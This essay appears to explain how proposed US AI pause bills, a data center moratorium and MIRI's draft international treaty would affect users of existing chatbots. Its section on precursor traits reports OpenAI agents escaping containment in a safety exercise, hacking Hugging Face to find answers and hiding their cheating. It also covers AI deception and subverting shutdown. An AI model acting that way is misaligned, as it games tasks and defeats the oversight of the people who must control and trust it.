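The word "sells" could also make the bill apply to many companies that have never trained a model. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models, and many small firms sell apps built on them. Ganglani tells people who build such apps that they are not the bill's target. That is probably what the sponsors intend, but a firm that charges for answers from Astra is, in a sense, selling advanced AI. If every such firm needed its own charter, many small products could disappear even though the models behind them were legal.

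If the charter requirement began on the day the pause ended, and the department took six months to examine each application, every company would have to suspend its larger models for six months or break the law. Legislators often avoid this problem by letting a business that applies on time continue operating until the agency decides. Sanders and Casar don't mention such a rule in their September 3 summary.

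Requiring approval before deployment is less of a threat to existing chatbots. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before they develop a system and get final approval before they release it to the public. A company can't submit plans in advance for a model it has already finished, so the procedure makes sense only for new models. An update large enough to count as a new system might have to wait for approval, but the old version could stay available in the meantime.

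### The ban on precursor traits

Even a small model could fall under another part of the bill. According to Roll Call, Casar drew attention to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the sponsors see as steps towards superintelligence. These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means giving people help they couldn't get without the model. None of these three traits depends on how much compute a company used.

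Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to a model with one of these traits. Roll Call describes a ban. Stan writes that the section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, and Ganglani writes only that the bill "regulates" precursor systems. The difference matters to users because a warning sign might lead the department to examine the model more often, which most users would never hear about, while a ban would require the company to remove the trait or the model.

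The weapons trait could already apply to Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats it as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one covers novel weapons. A literal ban on the capacity for uplift could therefore make Claude Opus 5.5 illegal. As with PauseAI's clause on dangerous capabilities, filters in the app might not change that.

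Anthropic could reasonably argue that it treated the model as dangerous as a precaution, before tests had shown that it helps anyone build a weapon. But a prosecutor could use the system card as evidence, while a competitor that tested its model less carefully, or published less, would be harder to accuse. Such a ban would penalize companies for being candid, and they might respond by publishing vaguer safety reports.

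Deception would cover many more models. Almost any chatbot, even a small open-weight model on a laptop, can write a phishing email, bluff at poker or play a character who lies. The sponsors presumably mean something narrower, such as a model that misleads its developers without anyone asking it to. In a recent example reported by Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, meaning copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

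Self-modification also comes in degrees. Ganglani points out that automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different training settings and keeps the best, is already a weak form of it. Some chatbots save notes about a user and follow them in later conversations, which changes the system's behavior but not its weights. A strict definition might require a model to retrain itself without human help, which ordinary chatbot apps don't do.

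Read literally, then, the ban would remove nearly every chatbot. The sponsors can't intend this, because the rest of their bill would have almost nothing to govern. A charter to sell advanced AI, for example, would be pointless if every model able to deceive someone were already illegal. A court would therefore probably read the ban more narrowly, and the department would have to decide how much of each trait is too much. That decision could matter more to current users than the definition of superintelligence.

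### Removing a capability or destroying a model

The bill also offers a milder remedy than a ban. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the summary's examples of subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. It would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which must include the time when a model is on sale.

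People would keep the chatbot, but it might get worse at something they use it for. When a programmer asks Claude to find security holes in their own code, Claude needs much the same skill that an attacker would need to break into someone else's. A cyberattack is unauthorized because the owner hasn't given permission, so a developer can't remove only the skill for unauthorized attacks. The developer would have to weaken the skill in general or check who is asking.

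Sanders and Casar have not been consistent about when a ban would apply and when removing a dangerous ability would be enough. Their summary would have the department remove the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Their press release of the same day extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A chatbot with that ability could stay on sale under the summary once the ability was removed, but not under the press release.

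The sponsors argue for the bill by citing things that existing AI has done. Sanders's office wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Casar said the industry had already built "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Together, his two remarks amount to a call to ban something that already exists. Casar may have meant models inside the laboratories rather than the ones in chatbot apps, but companies often sell the same models they test.

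Destruction would apply only to superintelligence, and it is the harshest outcome for users because nobody can undo it. If the department ordered OpenAI to switch off a model and a court later overturned the order, the model could be back the same day. But if OpenAI had deleted every copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again, which would take months and might need the department's approval. A rule that delayed destruction until all appeals were over would protect users from a mistaken decision. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions destruction in one line and describes no procedure.

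### How the penalties could make companies withdraw models early

The penalties could take a chatbot off the market without any order from the department. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as a court order to dissolve the business. Both penalties would apply to open violations of the pauses and prohibitions and to attempts to get around them.

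Executives are less willing to risk prison than a fine. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 2% chance that a court would find its best model illegal. If the penalty were a $1 billion fine, the expected cost would be $20 million, which a company earning billions from the model might accept. Few executives would accept a 2% chance of 20 years in prison. They would be more likely to withdraw the model, or replace it with a weaker one, until the department told them the original was legal.

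Dissolving a company would also affect products that the rest of the bill doesn't cover. If a court dissolved OpenAI because of one research model, ChatGPT and the small models in it would shut down too, unless another company bought the service.

The penalties would apply to anyone who deploys a banned system as well as anyone who builds one. But Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which suggests that they had the builders of new systems in mind rather than companies that still offer an older model.

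### Are existing models exempt?

Sanders and Casar mention no exemption for existing models in their summary or in the September 3 press release. The Associated Press, Roll Call and Stan don't report one either. The bill may still contain one, since a short summary can leave out details. But the sponsors would probably have advertised an exemption, because it would reassure the many people who would want to know whether they could keep ChatGPT.

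Casar has given a more limited assurance, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The 10^25 threshold supports this, because most AI systems fall far below it. A post on X with 309,000 views was therefore wrong to claim that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. But the assurance covers only the pause, and people's access to a model above the threshold would also depend on whether its developer got a charter and whether the model had a banned trait.

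The bill's opponents have mostly focused on future AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances" and argued that China would not stop just because the United States did. ITIF (2026) warned of lost medical and economic benefits but did not claim that people would lose products they already had.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one that lasted for years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports stronger safety rules, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

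ITIF and Marcus published their objections on September 3, before the text was public. Ganglani, who wrote in October, criticizes the definitions more directly, arguing that Congress would outlaw ordinary frontier research if it defined superintelligence too broadly, while too narrow a definition would apply to nothing until it was too late. Ganglani considers the term "precursor" even vaguer and thinks it should worry engineers more than the prison sentence does.

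Supporters could reply that any law against a technology that doesn't exist yet has to describe it in general terms, and that an expert department can fill in the details later. This is a fair defense of the ban on superintelligence, but it works less well for the precursor traits, because existing models have some of them and the sponsors could name the models they want to exclude.

Some employees of AI companies also support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, welcomed "a ban on superintelligence development", which again concerns systems that companies have not built yet.

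The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press, and like other unfinished bills it will expire in January. A new version could protect current users without weakening the ban on superintelligence. It could let existing services continue while the department considers their charters, and set a minimum level for each precursor trait so that being able to bluff at poker would not make a chatbot illegal.

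## Would chatbots keep running under an international halt?

Under the most detailed draft treaty, companies could keep running their existing chatbots in data centers open to international inspectors, and people could keep using downloaded models at home without inspection. Four researchers at MIRI published the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They want governments to halt work on more capable general-purpose AI until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt.

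A chatbot could still disappear in two situations. If inspectors couldn't check what a data center's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. An existing model might also turn out to be good enough at AI research to be dangerous, and the draft has no clear procedure for that case.

### Limits on training but not on running

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A new Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. The main limits apply to training runs:

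| FLOP in one training run | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a company would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would both have to agree in writing. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

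Nearly every leading chatbot runs on a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but that training is over, and answering questions doesn't add to the training compute. The only AI that Article I bans deploying is superintelligence, which the treaty text defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

However, no article expressly gives companies the right to run existing models. The permission follows from the lack of a ban and from a brief mention of "permitted inference" in Article VII. The clearest assurance is in the authors' commentary, where they write that there are legitimate reasons to use AI chips to "run existing AI services like (extant versions of) ChatGPT". Governments negotiating a real treaty could easily leave the commentary out. Still, this gives users more assurance than PauseAI's treaty, under which an agency would have to approve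 deployments.

"Extant" presumably means in existence when the agreement takes effect. A company could also release a model it had finished training but not launched by then, so subscribers might get one more upgrade.

Most repairs could go ahead too. Meta could train Llama 3.1 405B on about 4 billion more tokens without approval, or about 41 billion with it, assuming training takes six operations per parameter per token. Correcting a specific fault usually takes far fewer tokens. Under PauseAI's treaty or the Sanders-Casar pause, it is doubtful whether a company could retrain a large model at all.

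Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because generating the model's attempts also takes computation. If each attempt took 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B could make about a million before reaching 10^23 FLOP. The draft doesn't specify whether the computation from several runs on the same model is counted together. A company might try to split one large run into many that each needed no approval, though on-site inspectors would probably notice.

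Companies could also change the app around a model, for example by adding filters. Research would be much more restricted. Article VIII covers work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and the commentary adds better methods for inference. A new technique that made an old model reason much better could therefore be banned, while research on a tool that diagnoses one disease from scans would be welcome.

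### Two users, stage by stage

The paper outlines six stages on the path to superintelligence, and the halt begins in the fourth. It also gives a timetable for bringing chips under inspection once the halt begins. The table follows one person who pays for ChatGPT and another who runs a downloaded Llama model on a home computer.

| Stage | ChatGPT subscriber | Home user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: The US and China track chips and tell each other about large training runs and launches | New models still arrive | No change |
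| 3: They negotiate limits and test inspections | New models still arrive, perhaps in a rush before the deadline | No change |
| 4, first ten days: Inspectors start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips, then those of more than 1,000 | The same models keep answering | The same model keeps working |
| 4, by day 100: Inspectors also monitor clusters of more than 100 chips | ChatGPT continues; smaller services may stop while their chips move | No change and no inspection |
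| 5: Researchers work on making superintelligence safe | Repairs and changes to the app, but no large upgrades | Can download small new models |
| 6: Countries build superintelligence with safeguards | More capable models arrive again | Depends on whether developers may release the weights |

### Inspectors in the data center

The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI data centers. Any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility the government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a large chatbot company uses many thousands of such chips.

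The largest data centers could stay where they are, in private hands. A company with 200 chips in its own server room would probably have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, and its customers could lose service during the move. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring in every cluster above the limit, although the authors' timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

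The technical body could use on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Chinese inspectors could enter ChatGPT's American data centers, though the most sensitive sites could limit foreigners' access.

Inspectors would mainly have to tell inference from training. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. The technical body could therefore require slower connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but leave the chatbot working. A very large model runs on several chips at once, so too strict a limit could slow its answers.

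If the technical body decided that its methods couldn't rule out prohibited activity, the operator would have to power the hardware off. The clause has no exception for chips that serve the public. This would be most likely in the first years. The authors think remote monitoring is not yet secure enough, and they cite an estimate of two to five years for developing reliable controls on the chips themselves. Until then, a data center would need continuous on-site monitoring or have to shut down.

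American and Chinese users would have some protection, because either government could veto the technical body's decisions. The US could use its veto to keep ChatGPT online, but China might then suspect that the same chips were secretly training a new model. Countries without a seat on the Executive Council would have no veto.

Inspections could also affect privacy. One listed method is to rerun a declared workload and check that the result matches. A chatbot's workload includes what its users typed, so the check would need at least a sample of their conversations. The proposal aims to limit what the technical body sees to what it needs, and it lists sensitive user data as something to protect. But under Article X the body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered, including any conversations it collects.

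### What if an existing model proved dangerous?

The draft has no recall clause like the one in the EU's AI Act. Article XIII lets the technical body test models, but only those that companies have trained or retrained under the agreement's declared procedures. The body couldn't test GPT-6 Astra under this article unless OpenAI gave the model substantial further training. Even then, the body would use the test to decide whether the general thresholds needed to change, and the model wouldn't have to pass it to stay on sale.

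If officials concluded that an old model was dangerous anyway, they would have several options:

- They could ban particular uses. Article VIII already restricts AI research, whether a person or a model does it, but enforcing this would mean checking what people ask the model to do.
- They could order the chips off, on the grounds that nobody could verify what the model was being used for.
- The US and China could amend the agreement to ban the model. An amendment needs only the Executive Council's consensus, so other countries could not block it.
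- If the model met the treaty's definition of superintelligence, Article I would already ban its deployment. Other countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the data center.

A strike would also cut off anyone whose ordinary chatbot ran in the same building. Under Article XII, countries must minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical".

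The authors left this gap because they hoped for an early halt. They write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures". They judged that the models of August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic now intends to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, so the same judgment would be harder to defend today.

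MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made a similar assumption in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that monitored chips could run existing AIs such as ChatGPT, which they described as "low-capability AIs", but they expected it would be hard to make sure that nobody used the chips for anything else. The draft's lead author, Scher (2025), also acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign uses of AI from dangerous ones.

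If governments adopted the agreement later, subscribers would therefore start the halt with a better chatbot, but governments would have more reason to monitor how people use it or to take it away.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A hosted chatbot sends each question to the company's computers, so the company can cut a user off at any time. A downloaded model is a file that works without an internet connection. Its developer can't switch it off and usually doesn't know who has a copy. People also share compressed and retrained versions, which no longer match the original file, so a search for that file would miss many of them.

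The draft estimates that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. It expects many such models to have public weights by the time an agreement takes effect, and says it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". It tries to prevent large modifications instead, so it sets a lower cap on further training than on new training.

A home computer is far below the limit for inspection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the H100 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By its figures, a single H100 would take 117 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. A home user could therefore fine-tune a model continuously for roughly one to three years before having to report it.

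Larger models could escape inspection too. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB of memory if each parameter takes two bytes, which 11 H100s would provide. Few people could afford that many for home use, but a small company or a university laboratory could run the model on its own premises.

### If only some countries paused

If only the United States paused, Americans could still use models from abroad unless the law also blocked them. Many of the best foreign models are open-weight models from China. The draft said in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began.

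If that estimate still holds and the company releases its weights, people could download a model as good as the frozen American ones about six months into the pause, and a better one after that. It might take longer, because developers who distill American models would have nothing newer to learn from. Congress could block foreign chatbot sites and ban American companies from selling access to foreign models, but copies on people's own machines would keep working.

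This makes a one-country pause easier on users but much less useful for safety, so the authors want a worldwide agreement. If China joined, its existing models would stay available on the same terms as ChatGPT, but its developers would have to obey the same training caps.

People in member countries could lose access to existing chatbots from countries that stayed out of the halt. In a post on how to deal with those countries, MIRI recommends banning imports of their AI services so that their companies can't undercut members by ignoring the rules. If the United States joined and France didn't, Americans could lose the French company Mistral's chatbot, even if its model was years old and weaker than the ones members were allowed to run.

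Member countries would refuse to sell AI chips to non-member countries, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Users there could still use chatbots hosted in member countries, but the draft mentions cutting off that access as a possible further step.

The terms for leaving the agreement would be even harsher. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, disable all its large chip clusters or hand them over. Article XV also requires that the country be unable to deploy "dangerous AI systems", which include systems above the agreement's thresholds. People there could therefore lose hosted chatbots that people in member countries could keep.

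### Could monitoring spread to ordinary use?

The authors concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the centralized hardware and the tracking of researchers. For chatbot users, the worry is that governments could use a system for detecting forbidden training to control what people ask and what answers they get. The draft lists a feature that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca. But a government with the switch could also use it against a chatbot whose answers it disliked.

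The authors mainly reply that carrying on as now would be worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. They also point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think shared international control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

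This comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon and think a handful of people will control it. It is less relevant to smaller abuses, such as officials reading chatbot conversations, which could happen without anyone seizing power. The precedents don't help much with these either, because few people have ever visited a nuclear facility, whereas more than a billion use AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more direct answer in "How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training a modern AI takes many specialized chips working close together, so governments could monitor data centers and leave laptops alone. They write that "most people wouldn't even notice the difference."

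That is a good answer for someone with an ordinary computer today. However, the draft defines AI chips to include GPUs, the type of chip used in gaming computers, and would let members sell AI chips only with the technical body's authorization. The draft's commentary concerns sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power and leaves the exact definition to a later annex. If that definition were too broad, buying a graphics card could require authorization.

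The answer also depends on whether progress in training methods stops. The authors assume that, without a halt to research, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall just as fast to catch the same models. It would drop to the capacity of a powerful home computer, about a third of an H100, in about three and a half years, or in just over two at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower the limit immediately, for 30 days at first.

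The authors consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible, and they cite this as a reason to ban the research. But the ban would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method. If enough of them succeeded, governments would have to inspect homes or accept that they could no longer detect dangerous training.

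## Would existing chatbots become dearer or harder to use?

Chatbots could get worse even if they stayed legal. If Congress froze the building of data centers, users would probably face tighter usage limits within a year, because use is growing faster than the number of answers companies can get from their existing chips. A pause on training would at first ease those limits by freeing chips to answer users, but it might raise prices later if investors stopped covering the companies' losses.

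### What the Data Center Moratorium Act would freeze

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. The bill could therefore cover a site below 20 megawatts if it runs a popular chatbot. The 20-megawatt threshold only adds large sites that could run AI but may be doing something else, such as hosting websites.

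From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed". Builders would have to leave half-finished sites as they were. Newspapers quoted a narrower ban on "all new AI data center projects", but those words come from the sponsors' *Section by Section* summary. Under that wording, a company could argue that it was allowed to install newer chips in its existing data centers, but the bill's ban on upgrades rules that out.

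The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. It counts server racks as part of the data center, so replacing an old rack with a faster one would surely count. Swapping a broken chip for an identical one looks more like repair, but chipmakers release new designs every year or two, and eventually the only spare parts on sale might be better than the originals. Companies could still install more efficient software, because software is not a building, equipment or any other "stationary" item.

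The bill does not require operating sites to close, and it does not limit what they may run. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, power, noise and wages, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. The reports must include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. A site that has had a tax break might be unable to certify this, but the only penalty mentioned is that the Secretary could withhold future permits.

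Ending the moratorium would be hard. Congress would have to pass laws that ensure federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to keep future data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, deny them subsidies, and give local communities a veto over them. One of these laws would then have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress is divided on most of these subjects, so the moratorium could last for years unless a later Congress repealed it without meeting these conditions.

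Companies couldn't easily build abroad instead, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, seem to have such laws.

The bill's chances have improved a little. Some House Democrats called for its passage on November 17, two weeks after their party won both chambers of Congress, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They would have to reintroduce it in January, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could veto it. Local rules may matter sooner. As of March, more than 100 communities had their own moratoriums and 12 states were considering one, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

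### The industry's warning

Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity, slow critical services" and raise costs for families and small businesses. McNeill also warned that it "risks rationing access to digital services".

The bill's text supports only part of this. The bill would hold data center capacity at its current level, so chatbots would run at the same speed at first and slow down only as use grew. McNeill's point about the wider internet has some basis, because the bill also covers large, modern data centers that don't run AI. Families might pay more for a chatbot but less for electricity, since the bill's supporters blame data centers for rising power bills.

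AI companies have already begun rationing use without a moratorium. In 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* The company also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and had lowered a default setting for how the model in its coding product thinks. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week grew to four million. This shortage arose even though the industry was building capacity very fast, so a freeze would make it worse.

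Subscribers are more likely to notice a compute shortage through lower usage limits, slower answers or a weaker default model than through a higher price. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), most subscriptions have kept the same nominal price while companies have added more expensive tiers, such as the $200 ChatGPT plan above the $20 one.

### When limits would tighten

Suppose people send a chatbot 1 billion messages a day, and the company's chips can answer up to 1.25 billion. The company can't add chips, but better software doubles the number of messages the same chips can answer each year. If use grows by a factor of *g* a year, the share of messages the chips can answer after *t* years is:

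share answered = 1.25 × 2^t ÷ g^t, up to a maximum of 100%

| Yearly growth in use | Daily messages after one year | Share answered after one year | Share answered after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 billion | All | All |
| 2-fold | 2 billion | All | All |
| 3-fold | 3 billion | 83% | 56% |
| 10-fold | 10 billion | 25% | 5% |

Under a freeze, usage limits tighten when use grows faster than efficiency. Spare capacity would delay this by six to seven months if use tripled every year, and by about seven weeks if it grew tenfold every year. If use only doubled every year, users would not notice the freeze.

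Use can grow even if the number of users doesn't. A person who used to ask for recipes and now has an agent write software may need hundreds of times as much computation. The example treats all messages as equal, so "growth in use" means growth in total computation.

An overloaded chatbot also gets slower. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one user as for several hundred, so companies answer people in batches. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, produces more text in total with each added user up to about 870. Beyond that, the total stops rising and each new user slows down everyone else, so the company must accept slower answers or turn some requests away.

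### How fast use and capacity are growing

Recent growth looks closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year. It estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, thanks to more and better chips. At those rates, demand outgrows supply by a factor of about 2.9 a year even without a freeze.

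The estimates are rough because Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind these tokens were, and some of the growth may have come from small, cheap ones. Its figures also show that requests with long inputs strain chip capacity more than ordinary chat does. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which a long coding session can reach, they could have produced only 500 million.

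Chat users share chips with coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that work by agents now dominates the traffic. If a company ran short of chips, it would have to choose between the two groups. A business that pays for every token is a more attractive customer than someone on a free plan, so free users would probably lose out first.

A freeze in the United States would affect most of the world's new capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone there. At 3.4-fold annual growth, the world adds 240 units of capacity each year for every 100 existing units. Without the American share, it would add about 67, and capacity would grow only 1.7-fold. The bill's export ban would reduce growth further.

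The ban on upgrading existing sites would hurt users more than one would expect from counting chips. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips serve models better than their raw speed alone would indicate. If Congress adopted the sponsors' narrower wording and let companies install those chips at existing sites, much of this gain could continue.

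The chatbot companies could also outbid other users for chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five outbid everyone else, they could more than double their computing power. That would raise costs for the businesses they outbid, and with use growing tenfold a year, a doubling would cover the growth for less than four months.

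In a shortage, Epoch AI expects ordinary people to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly, rather than be priced out. It expects the largest models to be used for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. This could happen under the data center moratorium, which doesn't restrict training.

### Where price cuts come from

A company can lower the price of an answer by buying better chips, switching to a smaller model that does the same job, running the same model more efficiently, or accepting a lower profit because a competitor charges less.

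Most of the savings come from new models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52% a year. Tokens that cost $10 would cost about $9.05 from the same model a year later, or about $4.82 from a newer model of equal quality.

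Other estimates of the second figure are much higher. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the annual decline at 13-fold. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, so their estimate best fits a buyer who is always ready to switch models. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months the company had a much cheaper model that did as well.

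Many buyers don't save that much. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancels out the lower price per token. Zhu's estimate of the yearly price change is also sensitive to which benchmarks are used to measure quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, against a total fall of 0.73.

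The 10% figure probably understates what companies could save on an old model during a pause, because it measures prices, and a company can keep savings as profit. If nobody could release a better model, companies would have more reason to compete by cutting prices on their existing models.

Serving models more efficiently can bring large gains, though often only once. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step instead of writing them one by one. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a chip's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Most large providers probably use it already, so they would need a new idea for the next gain.

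Competition, too, can only lower prices so far. Epoch AI guesses that about half the price of OpenAI's models is gross margin, the part left after the cost of running them. If competitors forced that margin to zero, prices would fall by about half.

| Source of lower prices | Data center moratorium | Pause on large training runs | MIRI's international halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | None installed in the US | Continues | Ban on research into more efficient chips |
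| Smaller models of equal quality | Continues | Continues below the threshold | Small runs only, without new training methods |
| More efficient serving | Continues through software | Continues | Ban on research into new methods |
| Competition | Weaker, because newcomers can't build | Continues among existing models | Continues among existing models |

A company could get around either the moratorium or a training pause more easily than both together. It could respond to the moratorium alone by training smaller models to save chips, and to a pause alone by buying more chips. Sanders is sponsoring both, which would leave companies mainly with software improvements and models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Training those smaller models could still be productive because training methods improve quickly, but a stricter pause that covered all training would prevent it.

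### Chips freed by a training pause

Most chips that train models can also run them. Suppose a share *u* of a company's computation already serves users, and a pause frees a further share *s*, which the company also gives to users. Its capacity for users then grows by this factor: 

growth in capacity = (*u* + *s*) ÷ *u*

If half of the computation already serves users, freeing a tenth of the total for them increases their capacity by 20%, and freeing the other half doubles it.

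AI companies don't publish how they split their computing between research and serving users, and the best public estimate is old. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on answering users. If OpenAI had switched all its research chips to ChatGPT, it could have handled about three and a half times as much use. The share that serves users may well have grown since, along with OpenAI's sales.

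A pause on large training runs would free much less than that, because most of the research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of released models. If a pause had freed $1 billion of the $5 billion, capacity for users would have risen by half. Researchers also run finished models, and a rule against training wouldn't necessarily stop that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

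The relief would be temporary if use kept growing. With demand outgrowing supply by a factor of 2.9 a year, a 50% gain in capacity would last between four and five months, and a doubling almost eight. But users might have looser limits for most of a six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

### Who would cover the losses?

Investors currently pay for much of what AI companies do. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. If OpenAI had to close that gap through prices alone, and no customers left, a $20 subscription would cost about $42.

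Investors accept such losses because they expect later models to earn far more. A pause with no end date would weaken that expectation, and investors might ask for profits sooner. OpenAI could respond with higher prices, more advertising or a smaller free plan. The companies that build its data centers are also financially vulnerable. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. That would leave them more dependent on savings and borrowing.

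However, a pause would also cut the companies' costs. If Epoch AI's guess about margins is right, OpenAI makes money on the tokens it sells, and its losses come from research, free users and other expenses. To break even at third-quarter prices, it would have had to cut its spending by 52%, or $10.9 billion out of $20.9 billion. Stopping only the largest training runs probably wouldn't save that much, though stopping most research might come close. The savings could also arrive slowly, because a company that has committed to renting chips for several years must keep paying for them. It would then have a reason to use those chips to serve users at low prices rather than leave them idle.

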